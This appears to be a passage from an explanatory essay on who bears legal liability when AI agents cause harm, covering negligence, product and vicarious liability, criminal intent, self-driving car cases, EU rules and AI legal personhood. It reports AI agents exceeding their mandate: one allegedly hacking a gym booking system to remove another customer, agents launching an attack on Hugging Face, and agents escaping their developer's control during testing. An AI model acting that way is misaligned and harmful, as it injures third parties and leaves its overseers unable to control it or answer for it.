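She might also argue that the company failed to warn her. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects claims that vendors didn't disclose their agents' limitations. The firm thinks negligence may become the dominant approach because it is so flexible. But a court could reduce her damages if she was careless herself, for instance by giving the agent a card with no spending limit. Many courts also refuse to award damages for negligence when the only loss is money. She would then have to rely on her contract, which may well limit what the company owes her.

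Strict product liability is more generous in one way, because a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The usual justification is that the manufacturer can make the product safer and spread the cost of accidents across all its customers. But US courts haven't settled when software counts as a product, and one bad purchase in 10,000 doesn't prove that the agent is defective. For design defects, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, which raises much of the same argument as negligence. Strict liability generally covers injuries and damage to other property, but not wasted money. If she had asked for lamp oil and the agent had bought petrol, which set fire to her kitchen, she would have a much better case.

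The rule that makes employers liable for their staff would suit her best. An employer has to pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well. If the company had employed a human shopper who carelessly bought the floor vase, his carelessness would count as the company's. But the rule applies only when an employee has committed a wrong, and in law a program can't commit one. A court could instead ask whether a careful human shopper would have bought the vase, and make the company pay if not. The court would then be judging what the agent did without having to decide whether the agent had a mind.

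It is also unclear who the employer would be, since the company built the agent and the woman gave it the job. This matters more when the agent harms a stranger. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user owes that customer something if the agent was working for him, but if it was working for the company that made it, the company does.

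Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence that the system caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI fits traditional liability law better than most people assume. The vase case partly supports this. A court would have plenty of rules to apply, but the woman may still lose her $900.

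### Whose intent a court looks for

Criminal law is harder to apply to machines, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. US federal hacking law, for example, covers a person who *intentionally* gets into a computer without permission. In the fitness-class case, the agent did the hacking, but nobody can prosecute it because it isn't a legal person. The user could be prosecuted, but he may not have intended any hacking, only to go to the gym.

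Courts therefore look for human intent. If the user told the agent to hack the booking system, he is guilty in the same way as an adult who sends a small child to steal. If he knew that it might hack the system and didn't care, he was reckless, which is enough for some crimes but not for others. If he didn't know that it might, no human intended the hack, though perhaps the agent did.

A civil case from Singapore shows how judges can look for a state of mind behind a program. In 2017, after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled them and argued that the other side must have known there had been a mistake. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the other side's programmer had known when he wrote the trading software, because the software could only follow the rules he had given it. He hadn't been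 planning to exploit a mistake of this kind, and the exchange lost. This method works less well for a language-model agent. Its developers may never have thought about the particular task it carries out, such as booking a gym class, so a court would learn little from what they had in mind.

A formal test of intention might show that the agent hacked the system as a means of getting the place. The court would then know what the agent was aiming at, but it would still need a defendant.

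In the US, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on an internet forum, proposes extending this to AI, so that whoever runs a model is criminally responsible for what it does. But a company's guilt normally depends on the employee's guilty mind, so courts would have to either accept that a machine can have a guilty mind or convict the company without one. Legislators often allow convictions without intent for minor offences, such as selling underweight bread, but such convictions are much harder to justify for theft or murder.

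Crimes of recklessness or negligence are easier to apply when a machine causes harm, since the prosecutor only has to show that a person took an unreasonable risk. A person was convicted of one such crime after the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

### Who was driving

Federal investigators found that the safety driver in Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety precautions and found that its software didn't allow for pedestrians who crossed the road outside a marked crossing. In 2019 a local prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

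The criminal courts therefore treated Vasquez as the driver, though she wasn't steering. Taken alone, that may have been fair to her, but she was the only person convicted, which is why people so often cite her as a moral crumple zone. Uber settled with members of the victim's family, so no jury divided the fault between Vasquez and the company.

In a later case from Florida, a jury held Tesla responsible for a fatal crash even though the driver admitted that he had been distracted. Fortune (2025) reported that the jury did so because Tesla's technology had failed. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot in April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend.

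In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee, who had already settled. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for the dead woman's estate and $23.1 million for her boyfriend. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

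The jury thus treated McGee as a careless driver and Tesla as the maker of a product that encouraged his carelessness. It assigned no fault to Autopilot itself, whereas people in the psychologists' experiments assigned some to the machines. The verdict also undermines Tesla's claim after the 2016 crash that the customer is always in control and responsible, because it shows that a carmaker can owe large damages even when the driver was in control and mostly at fault.

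Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists a brief that the Chamber and other business groups filed in July. The groups object to the size of the punitive damages and to any duty for carmakers to add safety features that aren't standard.

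Neither approach works for a car with nobody in the driving seat. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket, because there was no driver to give it to. A state law that took effect in July 2026 treats the manufacturer as the one who broke the rule in such cases, and lets officers send it a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The state's motor vehicle department can investigate the company and restrict its permit, though the notice itself isn't a fine.

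Britain has chosen a similar approach. The policy institute interface suggests that the country's Automated Vehicles Act could be a model for AI agents, because it moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. This is easier for cars than for most agents. A regulator can approve a car for certain roads and name the company that answers for it, but a single agent may do tasks as different as shopping and rewriting a firm's accounts.

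### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says AI agents "launched a cyberattack", and in the next sentence calls it "OpenAI's attack". The attack can be both the agents' and OpenAI's, just as a delivery driver's crash can also be his employer's.

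Bonta doesn't need to prove that the agents intended anything, or even that an employee intended the attack. He relies on a law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

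*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." His case doesn't require a claim this strong, because the company could be fully liable even if some of the agents also deserved blame.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. This could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors. But if the whole industry knew that agents escape, OpenAI could hardly say that it didn't foresee this. Following industry practice also doesn't always protect a company. In 1932 Judge Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost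 in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs did at the time. He thought a whole industry could be too slow to take a precaution.

The state is suing two OpenAI organisations and wants up to $2,500 for each violation by either one. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both organisations, the total would be at most $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and court orders forcing the company to change how it tests its models. The court hasn't yet ruled on the state's allegations.

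### Europe's new rules and what they leave out

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products and explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can take into account that a product goes on learning after its sale, so a manufacturer can't escape liability just because the product learned the harmful behaviour later. The court can also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

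This would help someone injured by a household robot. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money wasted on an unwanted purchase, so it wouldn't help the woman with the vase. It wouldn't help the baker whose receipts the bookkeeping agent deleted either, because it excludes data used for professional purposes.

Both would have to rely on rules that require fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. Under it, courts could have presumed in some cases that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI system to do what it did, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. So the baker still has to prove fault under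 his own country's law.

He would normally claim against the bookkeeping firm, which chose the agent and let it work on his files. The model's developer has no contract with him. The firm might try to recover the money from the developer, but their contract may limit what the developer has to pay. The developer can therefore end up paying the least, even though it knows the most about how the model behaves. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise concludes that essential gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for model developers.

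In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, although experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. Congress is drafting bills. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to hold AI companies liable for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

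Very large disasters are a special problem for liability, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $100 million, so liability gives it only a hundredth of the right incentive to be careful. In a 2024 article, Weil suggested that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal such a risk. The company would then pay for the danger while it still had money. However, a judge would have to estimate how close a small accident had come to being a disaster, which nobody has much practice doing.

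### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have borrowed a way of sorting AI systems from medieval English law on animals. According to Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), that law distinguished safe dogs, dangerous dogs with owners, foxes and wolves. The categories were practical ways to decide who should pay for a bite and which animals to get rid of, not moral judgements about the animals. The Harvard team sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

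| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can answer for it | *Pomeranian*, such as a city's advice chatbot: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | *Pit bull*, such as an automated car: regulators watch it closely, and its maker or user is liable |
| Nobody clearly can | *Fox*, such as a free model that thousands of people have copied and changed: society mostly tolerates it | *Wolf*, such as a network of agents that earns its own money and creates more agents: courts may find nobody to hold liable |

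The scheme can be applied without knowing whether the machine has intentions, just as medieval courts didn't need a theory of dogs' minds. It also shows why different agents need different rules. But deciding which category a system belongs in can be the hardest part. Farrar describes the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, although it is known who built and ran the agents. By the team's two criteria, they look more like escaped pit bulls.

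The difference matters because the owner of a pit bull still has to pay. If a company could avoid liability by losing control of its AI system, as if a pit bull had become a wolf, it would gain by being careless. A sensible version of the rule would keep the company liable for a system that escapes, however long it has been loose. Chesterman (2026), in *When AI agents go rogue, who’s to blame?*, thinks that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that the harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control.

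### Could a machine be a legal person?

Some people would make the machine itself legally responsible. A legal person doesn't have to be human. Fourie explains that legal personhood is a formal device that allows something to have rights and duties. Legal *agency* is the further ability to create rights and duties by one's own actions. A newborn baby, for example, has legal personhood but not legal agency, so she can inherit a house but can't sell it.

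Moral agency differs from legal agency. Fourie, following Kant, holds that the law concerns how people's actions affect one another, whereas morality also concerns their motives. For example, a man who pays his taxes only because he fears prison has fully complied with the law.

Fourie sorts agency by whether it is legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. An adult who signs a contract is an individual, human, legal agent, and nobody disputes that such agents exist. A corporation is uncontroversially a collective, non-human, legal agent, but whether it can also be a moral agent is contested. An AI system would be an individual, non-human agent, and Fourie considers both legal and moral agency of this kind controversial. He thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the requirements for moral agency, but a system could be a legal agent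 without meeting them.

The corporation is the obvious precedent. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's organisation chart and decision-making rules combine the acts of individuals into a decision of the company's own. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed this idea in *Group Agency* (2011). Their argument relies on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a product, and agree to do so only if it is safe and will sell.

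| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company's rule is to vote on each of the two questions separately and act on the answers, it will release the product even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. We can't explain this decision just by what most of the directors wanted. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can really be an agent, with views and goals that aren't simply those of its members.

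Manuel Velasquez argued against French that a company's actions always begin with its members. He held that only people have real intentions, and that a company has them at most in an "as-if" sense. He could say that the directors in the example chose the voting rule, so the release still began with them. But Velasquez accepted that courts often treat companies as if they had intentions. So even if he is right about companies, and someone like Searle is right about machines, legislators could still make a machine a legal agent.

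Lawmakers and experts disagree about whether AI systems should be legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to pay for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected in an open letter, and the Commission didn't take up the idea. In the US, Idaho and Utah have passed laws against giving AI systems legal personhood.

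The main objection to making an AI agent a legal person is that its makers could escape liability. A company could put a risky agent in charge of a business, give it $1,000 and keep the profits. If the agent ruined somebody, the victim could recover only the $1,000 from it. People already use companies that own almost nothing in a similar way, and judges sometimes make the people behind such a company pay. An AI person would also have no directors who might go to prison, and the threat of bankruptcy might not deter it.

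Fourie replies that legal agency for a machine should add to the responsibility of its developers, owners and users, not replace it. An employee is still a legal agent when she works for a company, and a victim can often sue them both. Lawmakers could similarly make the machine liable without releasing anyone else, and require its makers to give it enough money or insurance to cover the harm it might do.

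This answers the objection as long as lawmakers keep to it, but it also makes the machine's legal agency less useful. If the makers still have to pay, a victim gains from suing the agent only when she can't find them or they have no money, as could happen with a wolf. Even then, somebody must have set money aside for her, which can be done without making the machine a legal person. In Britain, for example, motorists pay through their insurance premiums for a fund that compensates the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers.
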